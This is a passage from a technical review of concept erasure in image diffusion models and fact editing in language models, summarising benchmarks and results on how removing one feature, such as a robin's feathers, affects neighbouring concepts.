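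The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images for each prompt. RECE, the only method not yet described, calculates new cross-attention weights directly, as UCE does. The table shows how often, in percent, CLIP detected each of three things in the images: the erased concept and its variants, the concepts that should have survived, and an attribute that had moved to the wrong object.

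| Method | Erased concept | Concepts to preserve | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

Accuracy on the concepts to preserve fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent. Three other models that answered questions about the images gave similar results. The drop is surprisingly large because most of these concepts are unrelated to the target. In EraseBench, erasing cats left houses and hot-air balloons intact. SEE's prompts may be more sensitive to small disturbances, since few photographs show a small red rubber elephant. But the unedited model handled them well, so the difference between the benchmarks remains partly unexplained.

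Erasing a concept lowered accuracy more on concepts closer to it. Saha and colleagues found this both when they measured closeness by the similarity of CLIP embeddings and when they counted how many attributes they had to add, remove or swap to turn one description into the other. Erasing "cup", for instance, lowered accuracy on wine glasses from 91 percent to between 41 and 47 percent with the four methods they report.

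In another example, no method could produce a blue chair after erasing "blue couch". Couches and chairs are both furniture, so the shared colour may not be the reason. Erasing "green broccoli" also removed green handbags, which have little in common with broccoli except the colour. But erasing "large bed" removed red clocks, which share neither an attribute nor a category with large beds. SEE's prompts could help separate these explanations. If erasing "blue couch" harmed blue chairs more than red chairs, the shared colour would be part of the cause.

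SEE's attributes are mostly arbitrary; a couch, for example, can be any colour. Because SEE pairs every object with every attribute, it includes unusual combinations, such as wooden pizzas, and a few typical ones, such as green broccoli. Saha and colleagues do not report results for the typical combinations separately, and even for green broccoli they erased the vegetable along with its colour. Their results suggest that erasing one concept can damage others that share an attribute with it, but they cannot show whether features that usually occur together are also removed together.

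### When an attribute moves to another object

Saha and colleagues measured attribute leakage with prompts that gave an attribute to the erased object but not to a second object, such as a prompt for a large couch and a donut. CLIP detected the attribute on the second object in 35 percent of pictures from the unedited model, and in 52 to 61 percent after erasure.

The original 35 percent is an average of 20 percent for colour, 30 percent for material and 55 percent for size, which is hard to judge from a picture. The increase from these figures is a better measure of what erasure caused than the leakage afterwards. Across the four methods with separate figures, colour leakage rose by 25 to 30 points, size leakage by 11 to 21, and material leakage by 10 to 30. Saha and colleagues conclude that size leaks most, which is true of the figures after erasure but not of the increases.

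The six methods rank in the same order for damage to other concepts and for leakage, with UCE causing the least of both and SPM the most. The two problems may have a common cause, though six methods are too few to prove much. SPM erased its targets least thoroughly and leaked the most, which counts against Saha and colleagues' view that leakage is a side effect of effective erasure.

Maps of the model's cross-attention suggest how leakage happens. In a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, the word "wooden" influenced the part of the picture showing the bench. After the researchers erased the concept of a bench from the model, "wooden" influenced the bird instead, and the model drew a wooden bird.

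The model's concept of a bird may still be intact in such a case, because a prompt that just asks for a bird contains no stray "wooden". An edit that removes feathers from robins could cause the same problem when a prompt mentions feathers. Given the prompt "a feathered robin next to a lizard", the edited model might put the feathers on the lizard. The prompt "a robin and a lizard" carries less risk, so an editor should test both kinds of prompt.

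### A fish and its fresh water

Kim and colleagues studied things that appear with a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention them, unlike leakage, which concerns attributes the prompt does mention. Pictures of the tench, a fish, often show fresh water, and Van Gogh's paintings often show stars. The researchers erased the fish and the style separately, then tested whether the model could still draw fresh water and stars. People counted how many of the generated pictures contained them, and found that existing methods had often removed them.

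Kim and colleagues also developed an automatic score. For stars, they used prompts such as "a calm depiction of stars", which mention neither Van Gogh nor any object besides stars. CLIP compared each picture with the word "stars" and the names of 80 unrelated objects. The score is the share of pictures for which "stars" was the best match. Over all targets and methods, the scores correlated with the human counts at 0.905.

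The table gives these scores and the percentage of pictures in which the erased target still appeared. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not report.

| Method | Tench remaining | Freshwater score | Van Gogh style remaining | Stars score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.95 | 74% | 0.89 |
| SalUn | 0% | 0.96 | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | – | – | 2% | 0.90 |
| UCE | – | – | 21% | 0.84 |
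| SPM | 46% | 0.96 | 10% | 0.82 |
| ESD | 4% | 0.83 | 0% | 0.77 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 0.66 | 1% | 0.76 |
| STEREO | 0% | 0.62 | 0% | 0.31 |
| MACE | – | – | 6% | 0.05 |
| ReCARE | 0% | 0.97 | 0% | 0.90 |

SalUn, which changes the weights most relevant to the target, removed the tench completely without harming the associated concept of fresh water. Concept Ablation removed nearly all of Van Gogh's style and kept the stars, while MACE removed slightly less of the style but lost almost all the stars. Removing a target can therefore also remove attributes that usually occur with it, but whether this happens depends heavily on the method.

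Kim and colleagues suggest that overlapping embeddings may cause these losses, which would also explain why erasing locks harms keys. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare losses in a companion with losses in a concept that resembles the target just as much but rarely appears with it. The study instead compares losses in companions with the general quality of the model's images, which it measures on a different scale.

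### Protecting the companions

ReCARE, Kim and colleagues' own method, first works out which companions to protect. It generates 500 pictures of the target, finds the 50 words that CLIP matches best with each picture, and keeps the 100 words that come up most often. It then measures how far each word is from the target:

distance = ‖ *e* − (*e* · *t*)*t* ‖

Here *e* is the word's embedding and *t* is the target's embedding, scaled to a length of 1. The formula removes the part of the word's embedding that lies along the target's direction and measures what is left. The method sorts the words into six clusters, drops the clusters closest to and furthest from the target, and then removes any remaining words that are too close to the target. This usually leaves 40 to 70 words. For Van Gogh, they include "stars", "moonlight" and "mountains".

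The training loss uses these words in two ways. One part penalises any change in the model's predictions for prompts such as "A photo of stars". The other trains the model, when given the target's name, to make the predictions it originally made for the companions, minus a direction that represents the target. In the nudity test, where the companion was a person, the score was 0.94 with the filtered list and 0.88 with the unfiltered one.

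The choice of which words to protect can matter a great deal. In a preliminary test, the researchers used STEREO to erase nudity while protecting different words, then ran a person detector on pictures of "a person". It detected people in 64 percent of the pictures when the protected word was "person", but in 92 percent when it was "figure".

An editor could use the same approach to protect wings and beaks while removing feathers. However, the filter meant to drop words too close to the target, such as "plumage", might also drop "wings", which may be the feature that most needs protection.

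The scores also depend on which model does the checking. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar model called SigLIP in the nudity test, AdvUnlearn's score rose from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest of any method and higher than the unedited model's 0.47. Their figures do not support their claim that the order of the methods is consistent between the two checkers. The small differences in the table therefore mean little, although MACE's loss of the stars is too large to dismiss.

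A companion, such as the fresh water around a tench, is a separate part of the scene, and a model can draw it without the fish. Correlated features such as feathers, wings and a beak, by contrast, belong to the same animal, and feathers cover much of the wing. If anything, they should be harder to separate than a tench and its water, but these experiments do not test that.

### Can a prompt remove the feathers?

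Prompting an image model for a featherless robin affects only one picture and leaves the model's concept of a robin unchanged. But the result shows whether the model can draw such a bird, which matters because editing methods like TIME and UCE can copy the model's output for a prompt such as "a bald robin". If the word "bald" doesn't change the picture, the edit has nothing useful to copy.

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested fourteen models on prompts that contradict how the world works. The title refers to a story about a turkey that expects food whenever the farmer comes, until the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving. Their benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios based on school subjects such as physics and biology, each with three prompts. The first describes the ordinary world, the second changes a law and states the visible result,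 and the third changes the law without stating the result, so the model has to infer it. For the robin, the prompts might be "a robin", "robins never grow feathers, so this robin has bare skin" and "robins never grow feathers".

The researchers also tested ten of the models on 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together, with a matching common pair for each. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, scored the results from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores for six models.

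| Model | Ordinary world | Changed law, result stated | Changed law only | Common pairs | Rare pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 | – | – |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 | – | – |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

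All fourteen models did worse when the prompt changed a law, even when the prompt also stated the result. The four closed models, including Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, did much better than the open ones. Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule, which gives a model zero for both changed prompts if it scores below 0.5 on the ordinary one. This rule affects weaker models most. BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that reasons before it draws, did better than BAGEL on all three kinds of scenario prompt.

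Rare pairs were much easier. All ten models scored only 0.07 to 0.15 lower on them than on common pairs. Models can therefore usually draw an unusual combination if the prompt describes it plainly. However, being able to add something unexpected to a picture does not guarantee being able to leave out something expected, such as a robin's feathers, especially since text encoders often handle "without" badly.

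Lei and colleagues also checked whether familiar names make the problem worse. In the prompts that stated the result, they replaced the names of the main object or attribute with descriptions. Scores rose for all ten open models, by 0.01 to 0.09. For a robin, the prompt might ask for a small songbird with bare skin and an orange-red breast. The gain would probably be small, and the test would no longer show what the model does with the word "robin".

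### Hairy octopuses

Research on rare attributes is closer to the robin edit because it concerns the properties of single objects. In *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "a hairy octopus" and "a shrimp made of steel". They argue that training ties objects so strongly to their common attributes that a model tends to ignore unusual ones. On five kinds of single-object prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 52 and the later Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged 79, as scored by a language model.

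Most of the erasure studies used version 1.5 or the similar 1.4. An editor who copied either version's output for "a bald robin" might therefore be copying a poor picture of one.

Jiang and colleagues improved the results without changing any weights. At each step, their method, CI-Diff, adds an extra term to the model's usual guided prediction:

usual prediction + *s* [ pred(*x*, hairy octopus) − pred(*x*, octopus) ]

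Here *x* is the unfinished picture, and pred is the noise the model predicts for it with each prompt. The term in brackets is the effect of the word "hairy", and *s* sets how much to amplify it. This method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's average score from 79 to 91.

The model's cross-attention maps again suggest an explanation. With "a brownish octopus", the influence of the colour word stayed on the animal throughout. With an unusual attribute, the attribute word's influence spread out and faded in the middle and later steps unless the researchers added the extra term. The link between an octopus's usual features seems to override the prompt, but the maps alone cannot show that the link causes the failure.

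Too much amplification damaged the rest of the animal. Averaged over all kinds of prompt, an *s* of 5 worked best, and at 9 the octopus became blurred. To preserve the shape, the method also uses the outline of an ordinary example as a guide. That would be a problem for the robin, because feathers determine much of a bird's outline, and the picture might show a bare-skinned animal with the shape of a feathered one.

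### Judges that prefer typical pictures

Most of these studies use one model to judge another's pictures, and the judging model may also be biased towards birds with feathers. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested whether automatic judges score a typical but wrong picture higher than an unusual but correct one.

The ProtoBias benchmark contains 45,400 pairs of pictures. In one example, the prompt asks for a bird on a rock in a particular position relative to a tree stump. One picture shows a penguin in the right position, which is correct because a penguin is a bird. The other shows a robin in the wrong position. The researchers also checked that the two sets of pictures were of similar visual quality.

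People chose the correct picture for 91 percent of the animal pairs and 82 percent of the object pairs. The automatic judges did much worse:

| Judge | Animals | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 54% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 62% |
| VQAScore | 51% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% | 32% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 32% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches a prompt, did worse because it usually gave the typical animal the higher score. The low scores of judges such as GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-4B are harder to interpret, since Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures and these judges may often give two pictures the same score. Roy and colleagues also trained their own judge on similar pairs. It was right at least 95 percent of the time for both animals and objects, so training can reduce this bias, at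 least for similar pictures.

A bias towards typical pictures could distort the results of a feather edit. It would make CLIP even less likely to recognise a bald sparrow as a sparrow. A successfully edited robin would also look less like a robin, so a method that failed to remove the feathers could appear to preserve the rest of the bird better. If the edit made an ostrich look more like a typical bird, a judge that only checked for a bird might miss the damage. That change to the ostrich would resemble the error some patients with semantic dementia made when they drew a duck with four legs.

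It is unclear how much the bias affects existing results. The ProtoBias task is to choose which of two pictures better fits a broad word like "bird", whereas the SEE task is to decide whether a picture contains a named object. CF-World used two judges, both larger than Qwen3-VL-4B, and Lei and colleagues compared the judges' scores with human ratings of 1,000 pictures. Agreement with the human ratings (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.71 and 0.76 overall but 0.58 to 0.70 on prompts with changed laws. The judges therefore seem somewhat less reliable for the unusual pictures that a feature edit would produce.

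Many tests also check only what the prompt asked for. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) points out that models add details nobody requested, such as white tiers on a wedding cake or a rider on a horse. Users rarely ask for feathers on a robin, so these tests would not check whether an edit had removed them.

### Dalmatians, apples and zebras

Several studies come close to removing one typical feature from a model's concept of one object. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026), for example, includes pictures of dalmatians without spots and churches without steeples, but it changes single pictures, not the model's concept of a dalmatian.

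Guo, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Attribute Unlearning*, trained image classifiers to discard information about a chosen attribute, such as whether a person wears glasses, while still doing their main task. This removed the attribute from every example at once, like removing feathers from every bird. The researchers say removal is difficult because attributes are mixed together in a picture and interact as the model learns, and both difficulties would also apply to the robin.

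Other studies change what a single object looks like by default. Orgad and colleagues wrote 147 pairs of prompts for edits such as making roses blue. *ReFACT* (2023) makes similar changes by editing the text encoder, and adds 100 edits to people's roles and the appearance of objects. Its tests include close neighbours, such as whether Prince Harry still looks like himself after an edit that makes Prince William the Prince of Wales. But these edits all replace one property or person with another rather than removing a typical feature.

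*Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024) offers the strongest protection for neighbouring concepts. Its method, EmbEdit, changes the default colour of an apple by editing only the text encoder's input vector for the word "apple". If a prompt does not contain that word, the model does exactly the same calculation as before. An edit to "robin" would therefore not affect the prompt "a sparrow", however similar the two birds are.

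This guarantee does not cover prompts such as "a robin and a sparrow", where the edited word could influence the whole picture. The edit might also affect pictures of Robin Hood, whose name contains the same word, and miss those prompted with "redbreast", another name for the robin. Because the method protects the sparrow by changing only the word "robin", it cannot show whether the model stores the two birds' features separately.

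Removing a zebra's stripes would test only some of the predictions. Researchers could check whether the zebra's other features, such as its mane and hooves, were damaged. They would learn little about whether the loss spreads to neighbouring animals, because horses and donkeys have few or no stripes. The okapi, which has striped legs, is one of the few similar animals that could lose them too. Removing a bird's feathers would test this better, because every neighbouring bird has feathers.

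## Does changing one property of a concept in a language model change its neighbours?

Replacing one fact about a subject in a language model usually leaves the same kind of fact about similar subjects unchanged, as long as the question mentions only the similar subject. If the edited subject also appears in the text, the model often gives the new answer for the similar subject too. It gives the new answer even more often when asked for other facts about the edited subject. Nearly all of this evidence comes from replacing facts about individual people and places in fairly small open models released between 2019 and 2024. No published study appears to have taught a language model that robins lack feathers and then asked it about sparrows.

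### How researchers test the neighbours

Meng and colleagues created the standard test, CounterFact, to evaluate ROME, their method of rewriting a fact in a single layer. On an older test, which checked edited models on randomly chosen facts, ROME and six other editors scored between 23.2 and 24.9 percent, while the unedited model scored 24.2, so the test barely distinguished careful edits from careless ones. Meng and colleagues reasoned that damage was more likely to reach related subjects than unrelated ones.

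CounterFact contains 21,919 false facts for a model to learn, each with about ten neighbourhood prompts. One edit, for example, changes the native language of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. The neighbours are other subjects for which the old answer is correct, such as the philosopher Montesquieu. The edited model succeeds on a prompt like "The native language of Montesquieu is" if it still gives "French" a higher probability than "English".

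With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the success rate was 83.0 percent before editing. It fell to 78.9 percent after editing with ROME, 53.9 percent after MEND, which trains a second network to produce edits, and 10.3 percent after ordinary training on the new fact. Meng and colleagues also changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in an older model, GPT-2 XL. After the edit with MEND, the model wrote that another physicist, Robert Millikan, also worked in medicine, but after the edit with ROME it still described him as an astronomer.

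CounterFact is an easy test, so a loss of four points may understate the damage to closer neighbours. Montesquieu and Darrieux share a language and little else, whereas a sparrow shares most of its features with a robin. If that makes the two birds' keys more alike, the calculation for a single linear layer predicts more damage to the sparrow than CounterFact would show. The score also compares the probabilities of only two answers. "French" could fall from 60 percent to 10, and the prompt would still count as a success if "English" stayed below 10.

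### When the edited subject is in the prompt

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made the test harder by putting the edited fact before each neighbourhood prompt. For example, the model had to continue "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows the percentage of prompts for which GPT-J still preferred the correct answer. MEMIT is a later version of ROME that spreads an edit over several layers.

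| Edit | Neighbour alone | Neighbour after the edited fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |

Even the unedited model did worse on the harder prompts, perhaps because language models tend to repeat what they have just read. An edited model should therefore be compared with the unedited model on the same prompts. Measured this way, ROME lowered the score by 4 points on the original test and by 30 on the harder one. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far any weight can move, did better than ROME and MEMIT on the harder prompts but was less reliable when a question rephrased the new fact.

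Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also wanted to detect changes in words other than the old and new answers. In one of their examples, moving the Louvre to Rome made "Vatican" more likely as well. They measured such changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ *P*(*w*) log( *P*(*w*) / *P*\*(*w*) )

Here *P*(*w*) is the probability that the original model gives to *w* as the next word, and *P*\*(*w*) is the probability after the edit. The sum runs over every word in the model's vocabulary and is zero if the edit changes none of these probabilities. When GPT-J was edited with ROME, the average was about five times as large on the harder prompts as on the original ones. With MEMIT, it was about eleven times as large.

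An edit to a model's robin concept might therefore pass a test whose prompts mention only sparrows, but still cause errors about sparrows in ordinary use. The model could complete "A sparrow's body is covered in" with "feathers" when the prompt appears alone, but with "bare skin" when it follows a sentence about robins. As with attribute leakage in image models, its sparrow concept may still be intact.

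A 2025 study of over-attention by Wang and colleagues explains much of this failure. They edited 1,683 statements one at a time and tested each edit in two ways. One test put the edited sentence before a question about a neighbour, as above. The other asked about an unrelated property of the edited subject. For example, after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to New York, the prompt might be "The color of Eiffel Tower is", and the model might answer "New York".

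After ROME edits to GPT-J, the edited answer had an average probability of 48.4 percent on unrelated properties of the edited subject, compared with 3.3 percent for the correct answer. On neighbouring subjects, the edited answer averaged 24.9 percent and the correct answer 10.5 percent. The damage to the edited subject is much worse than the damage to its neighbours. It also doesn't fit the pattern that the human findings predict, because changing a tower's city also changed its colour, though the two have little to do with each other.

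To find the cause, Wang and colleagues copied signals from the edited model into the original one and checked whether the error appeared. They mainly suspected attention, which determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. In the neighbour test, the edit lowered the probability of the correct answer by a total of 5.26 points. Copying the attention output from six layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points. ROME changes no weights in the attention modules, so their output must have changed because the edited layer altered their input.

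After an edit, some attention heads (the separate units within an attention module) gave too much weight to the name of the edited subject. The edited answer tended to be more probable when this shift was larger in the most affected heads, with a correlation of 0.55 for neighbours and 0.53 for unrelated properties. Restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers reduced the probability of the edited answer by 54 percent on one test and 90 percent on the other.

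Their repair adds a penalty while ROME searches for its new output. The penalty applies only to heads that give the subject more weight than any head in the same layer did before the edit. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model preferred the correct answer.

| Model | Question about | Unedited | ROME | ROME with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | A neighbour | 62 | 30 | 49 |
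| GPT-J | Another property of the subject | 80 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3 8B | A neighbour | 64 | 52 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | Another property of the subject | 93 | 29 | 48 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | A neighbour | 58 | 9 | 35 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Another property of the subject | 84 | 15 | 35 |

In GPT-J and Llama 3, the penalty recovers more than half of the information lost about neighbouring concepts, but much less of the information lost about the edited subject. If it were used in an edit that gave the robin bare skin, the model's information about the sparrow would probably be better preserved than its other information about the robin.

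### Does similarity predict which neighbours change?

*RippleBench* reports that removing a whole topic most damages the topics nearest to it, as the linear-layer calculation suggests. For edits to single facts, *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that unwanted side effects come mainly from correlations inside the model. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes the same line of work as showing that knowledge with similar embeddings is more at risk of these side effects.

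*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to use this to predict side effects before an edit. It measures how much two facts overlap by taking the cosine between the model's internal representations of them. This requires only a partial run of the model on each fact, which is much faster than an earlier method that calculated how every weight would respond. The paper separates side effects on facts about the same subject from side effects on facts that only overlap inside the model. Tests built around subjects often miss the second kind, according to the paper. Tests that use a hand-written list of birds could miss them too.

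The cosine isn't a complete guide, however. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compared the keys of edited facts with those of nearby facts and found that the effect of an edit did not rise steadily with their similarity. To explain this, the paper also compares the outputs that the two facts need. Similar keys can help a change reach a related fact that should change too, but they can cause a conflict if the two facts need different outputs. For example, a similar key would help with "redbreast", which needs the same new output as "robin", but could cause a conflict with "sparrow", which needs to keep its old output.

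The same paper reports that unintended changes are more likely among facts in a dense region. This supports the prediction that editing an animal concept will do more damage than editing an artifact concept, but the simpler account based on overall similarity also predicts it.

After ordinary training on a new fact, a model can give the same answer to other questions in a way that similarity between subjects does not explain. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained on the false statement that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago. The model then used "79" for how fast mammals run, how far they travel and how much DNA they have. Facts that contradicted what the model had learned spread significantly more than ordinary facts or randomly jumbled ones.

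*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found the same effect with the colour vermilion. After training on a text that used the word where it was unexpected, a model gave vermilion as the colour of unrelated things, including some whose colour it had previously predicted with high confidence. The best predictor of this spread was the probability the model assigned to the word before training. The new answer seems to spread to questions that call for the same kind of answer, such as a number or a colour. A researcher who trains a model on featherless robins should therefore test whether its answers about what covers lizards and sofas change, as well as its answers about sparrows.

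After the robin edit, a model might also stop attributing feathers to sparrows because it infers the change from robins, rather than because the edit interfered with its concept of a sparrow. According to *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), a stated fact about one entity influences a model's predictions about others because the model extends properties from one thing to others. The paper also notes a problem with testing this on real animals: researchers cannot control which animals and properties the model has already seen together. If the model still attributed feathers to sparrows after the edit, the reason could be that it had read about sparrows' feathers thousands of times.

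### From individuals to concepts

Unlike Darrieux and the Eiffel Tower, which are individuals, robin and bird are concepts with members. For ConceptEdit, a 2024 benchmark, Wang and colleagues replaced the definitions of 452 concepts with those of other concepts, then asked the model whether known members still belonged. For example, an edit might define a publisher as a very tall building, and the test would be whether the model still classified Victoria University Press as a publisher.

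After ROME edits to LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, about a third of these answers changed (33 percent when the new definition came from a related concept and 35 percent otherwise). The benchmark counts a change as a success, because a publishing house is not a tall building. If an edit removed only one typical feature, a change would count as a failure, because robins and sparrows should remain birds and losing a third of the members would be serious damage.

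In the same model, fine-tuning brought the generated definition closer to the new one in 366 cases and left it close to the original in 71, but it changed fewer than 1 percent of the answers about the concept's members. The model could repeat the new definition without applying it. An editor who removes feathers from the concept of bird might find that the edit changed too little, because the model still gives feathers to robins and sparrows.

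*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests the opposite direction, whether changing a concept's category also changes its properties. If an edit makes a cobra a kind of dog, the model should also predict that cobras bark and play fetch. The dataset has 976 such edits, covering animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. The edits don't state the new properties, but the model should still gain those that belong only to the new category and keep those that both categories share, such as having four legs when a pitbull becomes a cat.

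The researchers edited Llama 2 7B. They also gave 19 people the same multiple-choice questions and asked them to imagine that the change was true. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Properties that should change | Properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 14 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning | 23 | 73 |
| ROME | 43 | 76 |
| New fact stated in the prompt | 47 | 91 |
| People | 86 | 91 |

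Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. ROME did better than guessing on the properties that should change, but only half as well as people, who adjusted the rest of the concept with little trouble. The editing methods did about equally well on animals, vehicles and the other groups. This doesn't support the idea that animals are harder to edit cleanly, but TAXI's questions are only about the edited subject, so they don't test whether other animals changed.

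TAXI also compares typical with atypical subjects. ROME changed 40 percent of the relevant properties for typical subjects and 45 percent for atypical ones. Powell and colleagues, however, used common subjects, such as the Labrador, as typical and rare ones, such as the Pekingese, as atypical. The common subjects appear about ten times as often in a large collection of text. The small difference therefore concerns how often a subject appears in text rather than how good an example of its category it is. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that work of this kind expects a subject given a new category to gain that category's properties regardless of similarity, although similarity affects such inferences in both people and models.

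*CaseEdit* comes closer to editing a typical feature. Its edits concern the uses, properties and usual locations of household objects. For each object, a language model first proposes an unusual place in the home, then writes an unusual use, property or location to match. These edits replace one feature of a general concept, as giving the robin bare skin would. Adding questions about similar objects would test whether the edits also change neighbouring concepts.

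### Too little change and too much

After one fact in a language model is edited, some related facts have to change and others should stay the same. If the footballer Lionel Messi joins a new team, the league he plays in may change, but his mother stays the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests both. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. Prince must then also be the new sibling's sibling. The change must also hold when a question uses his full name, Prince Roger Nelson, or refers to him indirectly, for example as the founder of Paisley Park Records. His existing sister and his mother should stay the same.

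The researchers kept only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly before editing. An unedited model would therefore score 100 percent on the questions about facts that should stay the same. The table shows the results for well-known subjects in LLaMA 7B, in percent.

| Method | Facts that follow logically from the edit | Unrelated facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 22 | 21 |
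| New fact stated in the prompt | 57 | 78 |

ROME missed most of the changes that the new fact required and destroyed about four fifths of the facts unrelated to it. Making the edit stronger or weaker would not fix this, because the changes are in the wrong places.

Well-known subjects were especially hard. With ROME in GPT-J, the score for facts that follow logically from an edit was 54 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject. Robins appear often in the text language models are trained on, so they would probably resemble the popular subjects.

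When an expected change did not happen, the model usually did not give the old answer. In a sample of 200 failed answers from LLaMA after ROME edits, 20.5 percent gave the old answer, 45 percent avoided the question with words like "unknown", and 34.5 percent were wrong or irrelevant. Counting only how often "feathers" appears could therefore be misleading. If an edited model described a sparrow's covering as "a mystery", the count would fall even though the model had not replaced feathers with another covering.

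Newer methods are better at preserving facts than at making the changes that should follow from an edit. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits to popular subjects. AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to directions that do not affect protected facts, preserved 60 percent of the unrelated facts about each subject, compared with 50 percent for the SUIT method and 22 percent for MEMIT. On facts that follow logically from the edit, AlphaEdit scored 21 percent, SUIT 26 percent and MEMIT 19 percent. These results may understate MEMIT's performance, because the model edited with it recognised the subject under another name only 13 percent of the time, compared with at least 87 percent for every method in the original study.

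Changing what covers a robin requires no change to the sparrow, so an edit can spread too little only within the concept of a robin. The model should also give the new covering when asked about a "redbreast" or about what covers a robin's wing.

### Separating one attribute from the rest

If an edit damages other facts about a subject, the editing method may be imprecise, or the model may not store the subject's attributes separately. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of a model's internal signal that carry only one attribute. They changed the signal while the model was running, without changing its weights.

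For the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", they replaced part of Llama 2 7B's signal at the word "Paris" with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. If the model then answered "Asia", that part carried the continent. They made the same replacement for "People in Paris speak". If the model still answered "French", the part did not also carry the language. The score for an attribute is:

½ (rate at which the chosen attribute changes + rate at which the others stay the same)

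A method would score 50 percent if it always changed everything or never changed anything. On subjects not used to develop the methods, a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6 percent, and the best method, which was trained directly on both goals, scored 60.1 percent. The best method could therefore isolate an attribute to some extent, but far from reliably.

All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, though they could separate language from continent. The link between country and language fits the prediction that correlated features change together. Latitude and longitude fit it less well, since Huang and colleagues had included them as an example of attributes with little correlation. But their answers do have the same form, as with the number 79 and the colour vermilion. Feathers, wings and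 a beak have both problems, because they usually occur together and are all answers to questions about what a bird has.

Attributes also became easier to separate in later layers. Between layers 8 and 16 of the model's 32, the rate at which other attributes stayed the same when the country was changed rose from 0.5 to 0.8. A robin's features may likewise overlap more in early layers, which would make them harder to edit separately.

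RAVEL does not measure damage to other cities, but its methods had to find a part of the signal that carries the continent for cities in general, including unfamiliar ones. If a model likewise uses one part of the signal for the body covering of different animals, an edit to that part would have to be limited to the robin's name to leave the sparrow's feathers unchanged.

### Teaching a model that robins have no feathers

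Teaching a model a sentence like "A robin does not have feathers" may not remove the feature. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found that current editors could produce the opposite result. They taught models either affirmative or negated sentences, then used both kinds as prompts. After learning that Danielle Darrieux's native language is not English, a model would often complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English".

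They tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four sets of facts, making 2,000 edits for each. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave exactly the word in the edit. Each cell has the lowest and highest percentages among the nine methods. A good method would score high in the first column of figures and low in the other two.

| Set of facts | Taught "is", prompted with "is" | Taught "is", prompted with "is not" | Taught "is not", prompted with "is" |
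|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 76–86 |
| zsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 82–92 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 67–82 |
| WikiData-based | 65–78 | 4–8 | 34–56 |

The last column shows the test closest to removing a feature. On three of the four sets, the models usually asserted what the edit had denied. On the WikiData-based set, they rarely repeated the new answer after "is not", but they still turned a denial into an assertion in at least a third of cases. Results on CounterFact were similar for a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, which turned denials into assertions 63 to 82 percent of the time.

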